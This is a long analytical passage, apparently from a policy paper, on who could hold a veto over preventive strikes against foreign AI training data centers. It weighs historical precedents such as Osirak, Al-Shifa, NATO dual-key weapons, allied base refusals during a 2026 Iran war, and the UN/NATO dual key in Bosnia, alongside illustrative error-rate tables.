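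On June 23 the Senate voted 50 to 48 for a House-passed resolution directing Trump to withdraw American forces from the hostilities. It was the first time both chambers had passed a concurrent resolution under the 1973 law, which does not require the president's signature for such resolutions. A White House official told ABC News that the resolution had "no significance" (*Congress passes war powers resolution, offering rare rebuke of Trump*, 2026). Trump later declared the ceasefire over and resumed the bombing. In November the Senate rejected another House resolution on Iran by 48 to 51 (CBS News, *Iran war powers measure again falls short in Senate*, 2026).

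The June resolution was weak because it lacked the president's signature. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot bind the executive without sending a measure to the president. Congress can pass a joint resolution instead, but the president can veto it, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. A president who starts a war without Congress's permission can therefore continue it with the support of just over a third of one chamber.

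Scott Anderson argues in *What Congressional Resolutions Mean for the War in Iran* (2026) that resolutions without the force of law can still have legal effects. Courts have usually stayed out of war powers disputes, partly because Congress as a body had not confronted the president. A vote by both chambers weakens that reason for staying out. Such a vote would do little to protect a data center, since no court is likely to hear the case before the strike.

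### Israel's cabinet and the Osirak reactor

Lewis and Tertrais find that parliamentary governments tend to treat nuclear use as a collective decision, while presidential systems leave it to one person. They count Israel in the parliamentary group. Israel's cabinet also voted on the country's best-known preventive strike, the 1981 conventional bombing of Iraq's Osirak nuclear reactor.

By the usual account, the ministers approved the attack in principle in October 1980, by 10 votes to 6, after months of argument. Prime Minister Menachem Begin had wanted broad support for it. The head of military intelligence and the head of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, had expressed doubts, but neither had a vote. The ministers left the timing to Begin and a small group. In May 1981 the opposition leader, Shimon Peres, learned of the plan and wrote to Begin urging him to drop it, and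 Begin postponed the raid. On June 7 he called the ministers to his home and told them the aircraft were already on their way.

The cabinet's key gave it real power to block the attack, because Begin sought a majority before acting and could not dismiss his critics without endangering his coalition. But the ministers approved the target more than seven months before the attack and left others to judge whether the facts had changed. This was tolerable for a reactor under construction, but an approval to strike a data center would go out of date much sooner.

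The Osirak vote is weak evidence about whether a cabinet would catch a mistaken target, because the ministers agreed that Iraq had a reactor. They disagreed about how soon it could contribute to a bomb and whether an attack would help. Historians still disagree about whether the attack helped. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argued in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) that the raid drove Iraq to start a larger, secret weapons program. Much of what is known about the cabinet's deliberations comes from participants' recollections, which is a reason to trust the vote and the dates more than the reported motives.

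### The Al-Shifa plant

In August 1998 a small group of American officials had to judge whether a foreign site had a civilian or a military use. On August 7 al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at al-Qaeda camps in Afghanistan and at Al-Shifa, a pharmaceutical plant in Khartoum, Sudan. The CIA believed that the plant was making an ingredient of VX nerve agent with Osama bin Laden's financial support. Its main physical evidence was soil that an agent had collected near the plant. A laboratory had found EMPTA, a chemical used to make VX, in the soil.

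The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report describes the decision. President Clinton met with a handful of senior advisers and removed a second Sudanese target, a tannery, because bombing it would kill uninvolved people without doing bin Laden much harm. Attorney General Janet Reno, who was present but had no key, had the most doubts about Al-Shifa. She worried about attacking two Muslim countries at once, and later said that the "premise kept shifting".

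James Risen of the New York Times reported in 1999 that analysts in the State Department's intelligence bureau considered the case against the plant weak. After the strike they wanted to say so in a report, but their superiors stopped them. A chemist working for the plant's owner tested other samples from the site and found no EMPTA. The government had frozen the owner's assets, but it released them in 1999 instead of defending the freeze in court.

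The evidence about how Clinton decided to strike Al-Shifa is good, because an official commission interviewed the participants and had access to documents. The evidence about the plant itself is less complete. Clinton and several of his advisers told the commission they still thought they had been right, but the commission knew of no independent evidence to support the CIA's assessment. The strike was probably a mistake, though nobody has proved that the soil sample was wrong.

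It is hard to say whether Reno would have used a veto. The State Department's analysts are a more promising example, because they doubted the evidence itself and worked for a different agency from the one that had collected it. If the rule had required their bureau's consent, the missiles might well not have been launched that night.

### The dispute over a veto

Americans have debated taking such decisions away from the president mostly in connection with nuclear weapons. A Congressional Research Service report calls sole authority over nuclear use inherent in the president's role as commander in chief. Supporters of broad presidential power also note that an early draft of the Constitution gave Congress the power to "make" war, which the framers changed to "declare". The Cipher Brief describes their conclusion that a president may start a war in the national interest, at least where no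 statute restricts it. Another objection to giving the defense secretary a veto is that it would let a subordinate overrule the commander in chief.

The opposing argument starts from Congress's powers to declare war and control spending. In a 1952 Supreme Court case, Justice Robert Jackson wrote that presidential power is at its "lowest ebb" when the president acts against the will of Congress. The president's sole authority over nuclear weapons is also fairly recent, and Knight-Boyle attributes it largely to policy tradition. The secretary of war and the army's chief of staff approved the July 1945 directive to drop the first atomic bombs. President Truman took control of further use in August, and the National Security Council put the rule in writing only in 1948. President Kennedy remarked in 1962 that there was no logical reason for the president to have this decision and that "history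 had given him this power."

Reformers have proposed several kinds of key for nuclear weapons. A bill by Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu would forbid the first use of nuclear weapons without a declaration of war that expressly allows it. In *The President and the Bomb* (2018), Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman suggested that the defense secretary certify that an order for first use is valid and that the attorney general certify that it is legal. Lewis and Tertrais reject a veto for Congress and would instead require the president, when time allows, to hear from the vice president, the defense secretary and the country's top military officer, none of whom would have a key.

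The case for a veto is stronger for strikes on data centers than for nuclear retaliation. A president told of incoming missiles may have only minutes to respond, while a large training run takes weeks or months. Both sides of the debate also generally accept that the president may repel a sudden attack without asking Congress, but a training run is hard to classify as one.

### The defense secretary, the intelligence chief and the lawyer

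The candidates differ in what they know, but also in how easily a president could get around them:

| Candidate | Can the president dismiss them? | Could a statute give them a veto? |
|---|---|---|
| Defense secretary | Yes | Doubtful, because a subordinate would overrule the commander in chief |
| Intelligence chief | Yes | Doubtful, but a duty to certify facts is easier to defend |
| Legal adviser | Yes | Doubtful, but a duty to certify legality is easier to defend |
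| Both chambers of Congress | No | Probably, by requiring a vote or withholding money |
| A few congressional leaders | No | Probably not, after *Chadha* |
| Technical assessor | Yes, unless Congress can protect the post | Doubtful, but a required written assessment is safer |

A *defense secretary* would know whether the strike was likely to work and what the other side might do in return, but would mostly depend on the same intelligence as the president to judge whether the site was training a dangerous model. Another serious weakness is that the president could dismiss a secretary who refused. If the veto then passed to the next official, it would only delay the president until someone agreed. In October 1973, President Nixon ordered his attorney general to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. The attorney general refused and resigned, his deputy also refused, and the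 third official in line carried out the order that evening.

An *intelligence chief* knows the evidence best but would be checking their own agency's work, as the CIA did in both the Belgrade and Al-Shifa cases. Giving a key to a second agency that had not collected the evidence would be a stronger check. Shanahan wants officials to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear planning. The same disclosure would help here, because an intelligence chief may not know that two seemingly separate reports both relied on the same model's analysis of the files.

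A *legal adviser* would ask questions the others might skip. Under the law of armed conflict, a data center is a lawful target only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage. In case of doubt, the attacker must generally presume that it is civilian. Planned military use can count, as Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* explains, but speculative use cannot. A commercial training run that might one day produce a useful weapon would be hard to judge. If the site also served civilians, some governments' lawyers would weigh the harm to civilian servers separately, while American lawyers treat the whole building as a military target once part of it qualifies. The adviser would also have to determine whether the state may use force at all.

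American government lawyers have seldom prevented the use of force. The executive branch treats the advice of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel as binding, according to Just Security. Speakers at a Brookings event said the office considers whether an operation serves an important national interest and whether its expected nature, scope and duration would make it a war in the constitutional sense. One night of missile strikes might pass this test if the lawyers expected no retaliation, but not if they took Hu Xijin's threat against the American mainland seriously. Jack Goldsmith, who once headed the office, argues in Executive Functions' *Law is Irrelevant to the U.S. Attack on Iran* that there are no effective legal limits within the executive branch, only political ones. Shortly before the May deadline in the Iran war, the State Department's top lawyer published a defense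 of the war as the continuation of an older conflict, as The Algemeiner reported in *US Legal Adviser Says Iran War Justified by Tehran’s ‘Aggression’ Over Decades* (2026). A lawyer whom the president appoints and can dismiss may still object to a strike, but the record gives little reason to count on such an objection.

### Submarine B-59

The most famous example of an extra officer preventing disaster comes from the Soviet navy. On October 27, 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis, American warships dropped small practice charges to force the submarine B-59 to surface. The submarine carried a nuclear torpedo, and it was hot and exhausting on board. Vadim Orlov, a signals intelligence officer on B-59, later recalled that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, lost his temper and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. According to Orlov, Savitsky calmed down after talking to the political officer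 and to Vasili Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff, who was traveling on this boat.

The evidence is weak for the popular version, in which a launch needed the consent of all three men and Arkhipov alone refused. Orlov's account appeared some forty years later, and Svetlana Savranskaya's *New Sources on the Role of Soviet Submarines in the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2005) draws on veterans whose memories conflict. Arkhipov said in 1997 that the danger came after the boat had surfaced, when American aircraft fired close to it and the captain could have taken this for an attack. It is also unclear whether the rules gave Arkhipov a formal key.

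If Orlov's account is roughly right, Arkhipov's standing probably mattered more than any rule. He knew no more than Savitsky about whether war had started, but he was a senior officer whom Savitsky could not dismiss. A defense secretary, by contrast, may know more than the president but can be dismissed by the president.

### Legislators

Unlike cabinet officials, members of Congress are independent of the president, since voters elect them and the president cannot remove them. However, most of what they knew about a secret foreign site would come from briefings by the agencies that wanted to attack it. Members of the intelligence committees can ask for the underlying material and call in critics.

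The eight congressional leaders who already receive notice of the most sensitive covert actions are the legislators who could decide quickly, but giving them a key by statute would also carry the most legal risk. *Chadha* struck down a law that let one chamber block an executive decision without passing a new law, and a veto for eight members would be harder to defend. A key for Congress as a whole would be easier to defend legally, but Congress is slow, and a public debate would warn the target.

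Congress could use its control of funding to make its consent binding. It used funding bans to force an end to Nixon's bombing of Cambodia in 1973. Two bills from the Biden years, the National Security Powers Act and the National Security Reform and Accountability Act, would automatically cut off funds for hostilities that Congress had not authorized. According to Just Security, the bills would still let the president respond alone to a sudden attack or to a "concrete, specific, and immediate threat" of one. A training run would be unlikely to meet that standard, so a preventive strike would need majorities in both chambers beforehand. Neither bill has become law. Even if one did, a president could claim that the Constitution allowed the strike anyway and spend the money before the legal dispute was settled.

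### A technical assessor

None of these candidates is likely to know whether a change in a cluster's power use points to training, or whether stolen design files describe a dangerous model. A technical assessor, either one expert or a small team, would judge whether a large training run is under way at the site and whether the resulting model could be as dangerous as the government fears. Whether a run is under way has a definite answer, though it may be hard to get. Judging the danger requires a forecast, and experts disagree about such forecasts even when they can examine the model themselves.

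The assessor would need the raw evidence instead of an agency's summary, because a summary would bring back the reliance on a shared source that the post is meant to avoid. Suitable people would be hard to find. Many of those who understand frontier training work for American AI companies or own shares in them, so they could gain from a strike that destroyed a competitor's cluster. Government scientists would have less to gain, but they may never have trained a model of that size.

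A veto would do much more than advice. Take again 1,000 suspect sites of which 50 are real, and a president who approves 90 percent of real sites and 10 percent of false ones. Suppose the assessor judges independently and approves 95 percent of real sites and 2 percent of false ones. These figures are again illustrative:

| Assessor's role | Real sites hit | False sites hit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 45 | 95 |
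| Advice that the president overrides half the time | 44 | 48 |
| Advice that the president overrides one time in ten | 43 | 11 |
| Veto | 43 | 2 |

The calculation assumes that the president is no more likely to override a mistaken refusal than a correct one. If presidents could tell the two apart, advice would work better than calculated, but they would also have little need for the assessor.

A veto also has the weakest legal prospects. In *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020), the Supreme Court ruled that Congress could not protect the single director of a consumer finance agency from being dismissed by the president. A single official with a veto over the use of force would be harder to protect. Congress could instead forbid spending on an attack until the assessor had delivered a written judgment, including any dissent within the team, and require the president to answer it in writing. For covert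 action, the president could attach both documents to the finding, which already goes to the chairs of the intelligence committees. The president could still overrule the assessor, but the committees would normally know about the disagreement before the attack began.

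## Allied governments as keyholders

The main attraction of giving keys to allies is their independence, since a president can dismiss a defense secretary but not a British prime minister. Allied governments have held keys to the American use of force in three ways: the United States promised in writing to ask them first, they physically helped operate the weapon, or they controlled something the attack needed, such as an airfield.

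### The Quebec Agreement

In August 1943 President Roosevelt and Prime Minister Churchill secretly agreed to pool their work on the atomic bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement*, as published by Atomic Archive, they promised never to use the bomb against each other, and not to use it against anyone else "without each other's consent". Formally this was a 2-of-2 rule, but Britain had no physical means of enforcing its veto because the United States paid for most of the project, built the bombs and flew the aircraft.

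Britain used its key once, in July 1945, when its representative on the joint committee overseeing the atomic bomb project recorded British consent to using the bomb against Japan. Churchill had agreed without much debate, so the episode doesn't show what would have happened if he had refused.

The arrangement also depended on very few people knowing about it. In a September 1944 note, Roosevelt and Churchill wrote that the bomb "might perhaps, after mature consideration" be used against Japan, and that their cooperation would continue after the war unless both agreed to end it. After Roosevelt died, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy, according to the State Department's Office of the Historian. Secretary of War Henry Stimson had to ask the British for a photocopy.

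When Congress cut off most atomic cooperation with Britain by law in 1946, few members knew what Roosevelt had promised the British. Leading senators learned in 1947 that Britain had a veto over American use of atomic bombs, and they insisted on ending it. Britain gave up the veto in January 1948 in return for a limited exchange of technical information. By 1952 it had settled for a vague formula about joint decisions on the use of British bases.

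A president who secretly promised an ally a veto over strikes on data centers would run the same risks. The next president might not know of the promise, and Congress might repudiate it on finding out.

### Thor missiles and shared bombs

From 1958 to 1963 the Royal Air Force operated 60 American Thor missiles in eastern England under a *dual-key arrangement*. The two governments agreed to decide jointly on any launch, so a British officer's key started the launch sequence and an American officer's key armed the warhead.

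Control was looser in practice. Betts (2025) recounts in *Nervous Allies and Trump* that a congressman visiting in 1959 found a British officer holding both keys, and that the Defense Department was indifferent when it heard. Even when each country held its own key, Britain could block only the Thor missiles, not American bombers and submarines elsewhere.

The United States also assigned hundreds of nuclear weapons to allied air forces for use in a war. The weapons legally stayed in American custody, but in some places that custody amounted to little more than the lone sentry Wiesner described. Congressional inspectors worried about a deranged individual, officers staging a coup, and, in a period of extreme tension, the host government itself. Betts argues that no other arrangement has come closer to giving allies real power to fire American nuclear weapons.

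Since the 1960s, permissive action links have locked American bombs on allied aircraft, so an attack needs both an American code and a willing allied pilot. Either government can stop that particular attack, but if the ally refuses, Washington can send its own aircraft. Betts concludes that under NATO's nuclear sharing, an ally cannot use the weapons when Washington is unwilling to, and cannot prevent Washington from escalating against the ally's wishes.

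The Multilateral Force was an attempt to share control of nuclear weapons among more countries. In 1960 American officials considered putting 300 Polaris missiles under the control of NATO's council. Later plans put jointly owned missiles on ships with multinational crews. For several years the allies argued over whether every member should have a veto, whether the United States should give up its own, and whether a majority could order a launch. Requiring several governments' consent risked paralysis, but the United States would not take part without a veto. The plan faded after 1964.

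The Europeans' own aims were part of the problem. J. Michael Legge, whom Betts quotes, wrote that it was never clear whether they wanted "a finger on the nuclear trigger or on the safety catch". They feared both that the United States might abandon them in a war and that it might drag them into one. Allies with keys to a data center strike would need only the power to block it, which makes the design easier.

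### Choosing targets in Kosovo

During NATO's 1999 air campaign against Yugoslavia, allies had a say over individual targets. NATO had shared control with the United Nations in Bosnia a few years earlier, but this time it kept the decision to itself. Its 19 members agreed on broad categories of targets rather than voting on each one. The American, British and French governments reviewed the more sensitive individual targets, such as those in central Belgrade or where bombs might kill many civilians.

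France objected most often. It resisted strikes in Montenegro, and President Jacques Chirac later took credit for the survival of Belgrade's bridges. Britain reportedly also had a say over targets for American B-52 bombers flying from its territory. Lieutenant General Michael Short, the American who ran the air campaign, complained that governments sometimes withdrew their approval when aircraft were already on the way, forcing crews to turn back. Some of the delays came from the White House, which was also reviewing targets.

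These reviews slowed the campaign but did not stop it. By most accounts, the list of approved targets grew from about 170 to nearly 1,000 in eleven weeks. When France blocked a strike on a bridge, the planners could choose another target. An operation against one data center has no substitute target, so a single veto would end it.

The United States also ran its stealth aircraft and many of its cruise missiles under separate orders that most allied officers could not see. The French defense ministry complained about this after the war. The B-2 that bombed the Chinese embassy flew under those orders, so allied reviewers probably had no chance to catch the mistake.

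### British bases and the war with Iran

In February 2026 American planners wanted to bomb Iran from two British-controlled bases: RAF Fairford in England and Diego Garcia in the Indian Ocean. Long-standing agreements allow the United States to use them only for operations that Britain has approved in advance. Britain withheld approval because it feared sharing legal responsibility for an unlawful attack, according to a Times report described in The War Zone's *U.K. Denying U.S. Use Of Key Bases Would Impact Bombers’ Role*.

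The bombing began anyway on February 28, but Britain's refusal made the campaign slower and more tiring for crews. Fairford is about 2,500 miles from Iran, and the B-2s' home base in Missouri is about 6,500. Missions from the United States took up to 37 hours, and flying from Fairford would cut that in half, according to The Aviationist's *B-1B bombers deploy to RAF Fairford* (2026).

Iran then fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that had not attacked it, and on March 1 Britain agreed to a narrower request. In *Prime Minister's Oral Statement on Iran*, Starmer (2026) told Parliament that American forces could use the bases to destroy Iranian missiles in their depots or at their launchers, which he called a "specific, limited defensive purpose". Young (2026) reported for Reuters that President Trump complained the prime minister had taken "too long". The first bomber landed at Fairford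 that Friday, and Drone Wars UK's *Use of Fairford for Strikes against Iran* (2026) dates the first B-1 mission to March 10.

Chatham House's *UK arguments for US operations from its bases blur the line* (2026) explains that the permission let aircraft from British bases strike only missile sites that Iran had used against countries outside the original conflict. They could not strike a site to protect American troops or Israel. Chatham House doubted that anyone could sort Iran's missile sites this way during a war, since some had presumably fired at all of these targets.

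It is also unclear who decides whether a particular site fits the permitted category. Al Carns, a junior defense minister, declined to say whether London approves individual targets, according to UK Defence Journal's *UK confirms limits on US strikes launched from British bases*. If it approves only categories, American officers make the judgment that matters most for preventing a mistaken strike. Britain also extended the category on March 20 to missile sites threatening ships in the Strait of Hormuz, according to House of Commons Library's *Lebanon and the end of UN Interim Force in Lebanon’s mandate*.

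Consent exposed Britain to Iranian threats. In July the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, kept the policy, and Iran's Revolutionary Guards declared Fairford a legitimate target. UK Defence Journal's *Iran declares RAF base in England a legitimate target* quotes their claim that the Americans had turned to Fairford's bombers after ships in the Indian Ocean ran out of missiles. If this was true, a British refusal in July would have hurt the United States more than the one in February did. Burnham said in September that Iran had "played a part" in an incident near the base, according to CBS News' *U.K. believes Iran "played a part" in incident near RAF Fairford base* (2026). By November the United States was moving aircraft out of Britain because of the Iranian threat, and Harding's *British MPs seek better protection for US war planes* (2026) reported calls to upgrade the bases.

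### When closing a base stops an operation

Other governments refused as well. Spain would not let the United States launch missions from two shared bases, and the American military moved more than a dozen refueling aircraft out of the country, according to WYSU (2026). Trump threatened to cut off trade and said, according to Fortune (2026), "we could just fly in and use it". On March 30 Spain closed its airspace to aircraft taking part in the war. TRT World reported that Italy learned of a planned stop at its Sigonella base in Sicily only when the American aircraft were already in the air, and that its defense minister turned them away.

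Saudi Arabia had more effect. On May 3 the United States launched Project Freedom, an operation to guide ships through the Strait of Hormuz. The Saudis barred American forces from using their airspace and Prince Sultan Air Base for it, and Trump abandoned the operation on May 6. The official reason was progress in talks with Iran, according to RANE (2026). However, Ynet's *Project Freedom halted after Saudi Arabia suspended US use* recounts that two American officials told NBC the Saudi refusal had forced him to stop. He had announced the operation on social media without warning Gulf allies. Saudi sources told AFP that American forces could still use the base and airspace for other purposes.

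If the American officials are right, Saudi Arabia's key worked where Britain's had not. This is probably because protecting ships requires aircraft near the strait every day, whereas bombers can reach a fixed target from another continent. In June 2025, American B-2s flew from Missouri to bomb Iranian nuclear sites and returned in a single operation. Britain knew beforehand but received no request to use Diego Garcia.

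A strike on one data center would look more like that raid than like Project Freedom. China's air defenses are much stronger than Iran's, so planners might want nearby airfields for refueling aircraft and fighters. But cruise missiles launched from a submarine would not need an ally's runway. The base key is therefore weakest for the kind of attack that a multi-key rule would most need to control.

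### Borrowing an ally's cyberattack

NATO's procedure for cyber operations already gives each contributor a key. At their 2018 summit in Brussels, members agreed on how to integrate "sovereign cyber effects, provided voluntarily by Allies" into NATO missions. NATO has no offensive cyber tools of its own. A commander asks for a result, such as disabling an enemy's radar network for six hours, and a member with suitable access decides whether to provide it. If it agrees, its own operators carry out the attack under national command and law, and they need not show the other allies their tools or how they got in. The United States, Britain, Denmark, Estonia and the Netherlands were among the first to volunteer.

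This gives the contributor a strong veto, because nobody else can use the tool. The other members can refuse to authorize the mission, but they can't inspect the tool to judge whether an attack on a cluster's cooling system might also shut down a hospital's servers in the same building. If several members have access to the same network, the commander could ask another after one refuses. NATO describes its mandate as defensive, so it would probably not approve a peacetime attack on a Chinese training run. The procedure is more useful as a model for a smaller group of states.

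An ally may provide access without knowing its purpose. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli sabotage program that damaged Iranian centrifuges, had to get into a plant with no internet connection. In 2024 the Dutch newspaper de Volkskrant reported that an engineer working for Dutch intelligence had helped to get it in, and that the Dutch cabinet had not known about the plan. By that account, the attack needed access that the Netherlands controlled, but the cabinet had no chance to approve or refuse it. To hold a real key, an ally would have to set conditions on how its access could be used before providing it.

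### Which allies could hold a useful key

A useful ally might control something the attack needs, be likely to suffer retaliation, or have evidence the United States lacks. These qualities need not go together. For an American strike on a data center in China, the main candidates compare roughly as follows, though these are judgments and a particular site could change them:

| Ally | What it could withhold | Exposure to retaliation | Separate evidence |
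|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | Airfields and ports near China | Very high | Its own satellites and regional intelligence |
| South Korea | Airfields near China | Very high | Some, though it concentrates on North Korea |
| Australia | Northern airfields and a joint intelligence station | Moderate | Much of it pooled with the United States |
| Britain | Diego Garcia, and possibly network access | Moderate | Strong, but much of it pooled with the United States |
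| Netherlands | Possibly network access | Lower | Its own hacking operations and knowledge of chipmaking machines |

Japan has the best claim to a say. Under a 1960 exchange of notes, the United States must consult it before launching combat operations from bases there. That requirement wouldn't cover a bomber from Missouri, but Chinese missiles might hit Japan anyway. In 2026 Iran struck bases in five Gulf states within 48 hours of the first American attacks, although the hosts insisted that their territory had played no part, as MEED's *GCC wrestles with costly compromise* (2026) notes. Refusing consent did not protect those states, so a rule meant to give a say to those who would suffer retaliation would have to include allies that contribute nothing to the strike.

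An ally is better able to prevent a mistaken strike if it has its own evidence. Britain and Australia have capable intelligence services, but they share so much with the American ones that their agreement might add little. A Dutch service with its own access to a developer's network could be a better check than a larger partner that mostly reads American reports.

### What an allied veto would add and cost

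Allies also refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with whether a target is real. Return to the 1,000 suspect sites of which 50 are real, and to a president who approves strikes on 90 percent of real sites and 10 percent of false ones. Suppose an ally with its own evidence is just as accurate, but turns down 30 percent of the requests it would otherwise approve because of an election, a trade dispute or a general dislike of the policy:

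| Whose consent the strike needs | Real sites hit | False sites hit |
|---|---|---|
| President only | 45 | 95 |
| President and an ally that repeats the American assessment | 45 | 95 |
| President and an ally that judges from its own evidence | 41 | 10 |
| President and the same ally, with the unrelated refusals | 28 | 7 |
| President and either of two such allies | 39 | 13 |

The unrelated refusals reduce the number of strikes without making the remaining ones more accurate. About four in five hit a real site either way. Asking two allies and accepting either one's consent recovers most of the lost strikes on real sites but allows a few more mistaken ones. The president could also abuse this rule by always going to the more compliant ally.

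The calculation optimistically treats the two allies' unrelated refusals as independent. Britain, Spain and Italy all turned down American requests within six weeks because of the same war. Britain's objection in February would probably apply to almost any preventive attack on a data center, because the owner would not have attacked anyone. If so, Britain would refuse strikes on the 50 real sites as well as the 950 false ones, and giving it a key would effectively ban such strikes.

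Supporters of allied keys could reply that this legal scrutiny is valuable in itself. British ministers must comply with international law under their code of conduct, and an American president cannot fire the British attorney general. Consent from several governments could also make a strike look less like one country's attempt to keep its lead in AI, although China would hardly see America's allies as neutral. Their consent would not make an unlawful strike lawful. According to Chatham House, the United Nations definition of aggression bars a state from letting another use its territory for an act of aggression, so an ally that lends a base may share the blame.

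Involving allies makes secrecy harder to keep. The Times revealed Britain's refusal nine days before the bombing of Iran began, and *Britain Cannot Claim Restraint While Enabling War* cites a Reuters report of an inquiry into a leak related to the security council meeting on the American request. A similar leak about a planned strike on a data center would give its owner time to copy the half-trained weights to another site.

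Allies would also need time to examine the evidence. A delay of a few days might be acceptable if the strike is meant to stop a training run that lasts months, but not if it is a cyberattack that depends on access the target could close tomorrow. Allies could prepare by agreeing on the evidence they would want and naming officials to review it. A president who expected them to refuse could still keep the operation on a list they never see, as the United States did in Kosovo.

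## International bodies and rivals as keyholders

An international body or the rival itself would be more independent of the president than an ally, but either might refuse every strike, whatever the evidence. The closest precedent is the dual-key arrangement that the United Nations and NATO shared for air power in Bosnia from 1993 to 1995.

### The terms of August 1993

In 1993, a year into the Bosnian war, the UN Security Council declared Srebrenica and five other places "safe areas" and told its peacekeeping force, UNPROFOR, to deter attacks on them. The Secretary-General advised that this would take about 34,000 more troops, but the Council authorized 7,600 and counted on NATO aircraft to make up the difference. This left lightly armed UN soldiers within range of Bosnian Serb guns and dependent on NATO for air power.

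NATO's governing council approved the terms on August 9, 1993, according to the United Nations' *The fall of Srebrenica* (1999). The UN Secretary-General had to authorize the first use of air power. An air strike also needed the agreement of both the UN force commander and NATO's commander for southern Europe. On paper this was a 2-of-2 rule, but each commander needed authority from other keyholders to proceed.

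The UN insisted on distinguishing *air strikes*, which could hit distant targets for a wider military or political purpose, from *close air support*, which protected UN soldiers under immediate attack. The soldiers requested close air support, and the request went up through the UN's headquarters. Yasushi Akashi, the Secretary-General's special representative, was usually the last UN official to sign.

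NATO and the UN had agreed on how to approve bombing but not on its purpose. NATO wanted to force the Serbs to lift the siege of Sarajevo. UN officials mainly wanted protection for their own people, and worried that bombing would provoke attacks on them.

UNPROFOR made its first request for air support on March 12, 1994, when a Serb tank was shelling the Bihac safe area and some rounds landed near French peacekeepers. The approvals took so long that no aircraft attacked. In April, as Serb forces closed in on Gorazde, American F-16s dropped three bombs on an artillery command post, and the shelling stopped until the next day. After a second air attack, the Serbs took about 150 UN personnel hostage.

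NATO could refuse too. On April 16 a Serb missile brought down a NATO aircraft that had made several passes because UNPROFOR wanted confirmation that a tank was attacking. NATO's southern commander then said he would no longer approve attacks on such small targets, only on strategic ones. After that, each organization was willing to bomb mainly the targets the other wanted to leave alone.

### Hostages after the Pale strikes

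On May 7, 1995, a Serb mortar round killed eleven people in a Sarajevo suburb. Lieutenant General Rupert Smith, the British commander of UNPROFOR in Bosnia, asked for air strikes, and Akashi refused. Later that month the Serbs took heavy weapons from UN collection points and ignored an ultimatum to stop firing. Akashi authorized strikes on May 25, and six NATO aircraft hit two ammunition bunkers near Pale, the Bosnian Serb headquarters. The Serbs responded by shelling the safe areas, and one shell killed 71 people in Tuzla.

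NATO bombed the same complex again the next day. By that afternoon the Serbs had captured or trapped more than 400 UN personnel, and Serb television showed some of them handcuffed to possible targets.

Documents published by the National Security Archive (2015) show how this changed the UN's use of its key. Smith recorded on May 29 that he had orders to put the security of UN personnel ahead of the mandate. His superior in Zagreb, the French general Bernard Janvier, told him to avoid anything that might lead to confrontation. On June 4 the Bosnian Serb commander, Ratko Mladic, told Janvier that the hostages' release depended on a guarantee of no more air strikes. Janvier refused to sign one, and the UN's later investigation found no evidence of a secret deal. The Serbs released the hostages between June 2 and June 18.

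NATO's key was also less available than it looked. Wim Kok, then the Dutch prime minister, said nobody told him that the United States, France and Britain had adopted an unpublicized bombing pause that June. American officials saw the pause as a chance to move peacekeepers out of reach before any larger strikes, but the Dutch battalion in Srebrenica was still within reach.

### Six days in July

Bosnian Serb forces attacked Srebrenica early on July 6, 1995. A Dutch request for close air support went by way of Tuzla and Sarajevo to Zagreb, where Janvier and Akashi had their headquarters. The main requests fared as follows:

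| Date | Request | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| July 6 | The Dutch commander telephoned after a tank fired on one of his observation posts | Tuzla approved. The chief of staff in Sarajevo discouraged the request, and staff in Zagreb agreed with him |
| July 8 | The commander asked again as shells hit the same post | Sarajevo preferred to withdraw the soldiers, and the Serbs took the post |
| July 9 | Sarajevo sent Zagreb a written request with a list of targets | Zagreb kept it as a standing request in case the Serbs attacked a new Dutch blocking position |
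| July 10 | The commander asked in the evening as Serb infantry approached the town | Tuzla and Sarajevo approved. Janvier waited for morning because it was dark and the situation was confused |
| July 11 | The battalion asked from about 7:45 a.m. | The paperwork reached Sarajevo at about 10. Akashi approved at 12:17 p.m., and two aircraft dropped two bombs at about 2:40 |

By then the town had fallen. The United Nations counted at least three, and possibly five, requests that officers at various levels had turned down. The Dutch soldiers had fired over the heads of the advancing Serbs but never directly at them.

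On the last morning, the Dutch commander had told the town's leaders to expect massive air strikes at 6 a.m., and his soldiers were waiting in their bunkers. His superiors believed they had promised only close air support, and were waiting to hear that the Serbs had attacked again. Officers later blamed the delay in Tuzla variously on an incomplete request, the wrong form or a broken fax line. Officials in Zagreb hardly needed a new form, because they had kept the one from July 9. Meanwhile, the NATO aircraft that had been in the air since 6 a.m. flew back to Italy to refuel.

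After the two bombs fell, the Serbs threatened to kill their Dutch captives and shell the crowds of refugees. The Dutch defense minister telephoned Akashi to ask for a halt, and Akashi agreed. The minister had no formal key, but the threat to his soldiers gave him one in practice. Over the following days Bosnian Serb forces murdered more than 7,000 Muslim men and boys, which an international tribunal later ruled a genocide.

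The early requests failed at levels not listed in the August 1993 terms. If four levels of the UN each passed on 80 percent of justified requests, only 41 percent would reach NATO. The same chain also distorted reports. On July 10 a UN official told the Security Council that Bosnian government troops had fired on a Dutch vehicle. The Serbs had fired on it, and the field had sent a corrected report that afternoon. One Council member asked the official to check the story, but apparently nobody did.

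### Moving the key

On July 21 ministers from troop-contributing and other countries met in London. The chairman warned in a closing statement that an attack on Gorazde would bring a "substantial and decisive response". In decisions on July 25 and August 1, NATO's council allowed wider air strikes and extended the protection to Sarajevo, Tuzla and Bihac. Akashi objected that these decisions made strikes almost automatic. The Secretary-General supported NATO and moved the UN's authority from Akashi to Janvier, which removed a civilian level from the chain.

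On August 28 a mortar round killed 37 people in and around a Sarajevo market. Janvier happened to be away on personal business, so his key had passed to Smith. Smith's experts concluded that the Serbs had fired the round, but a detachment of his troops was still crossing Serb-held territory on its way out of Gorazde. He called Mladic to secure their passage, without mentioning the finding or his plans. Once the detachment had left Bosnia that evening, Smith turned the key without consulting the UN's leaders or the governments that had contributed troops. UN headquarters learned of it six hours later.

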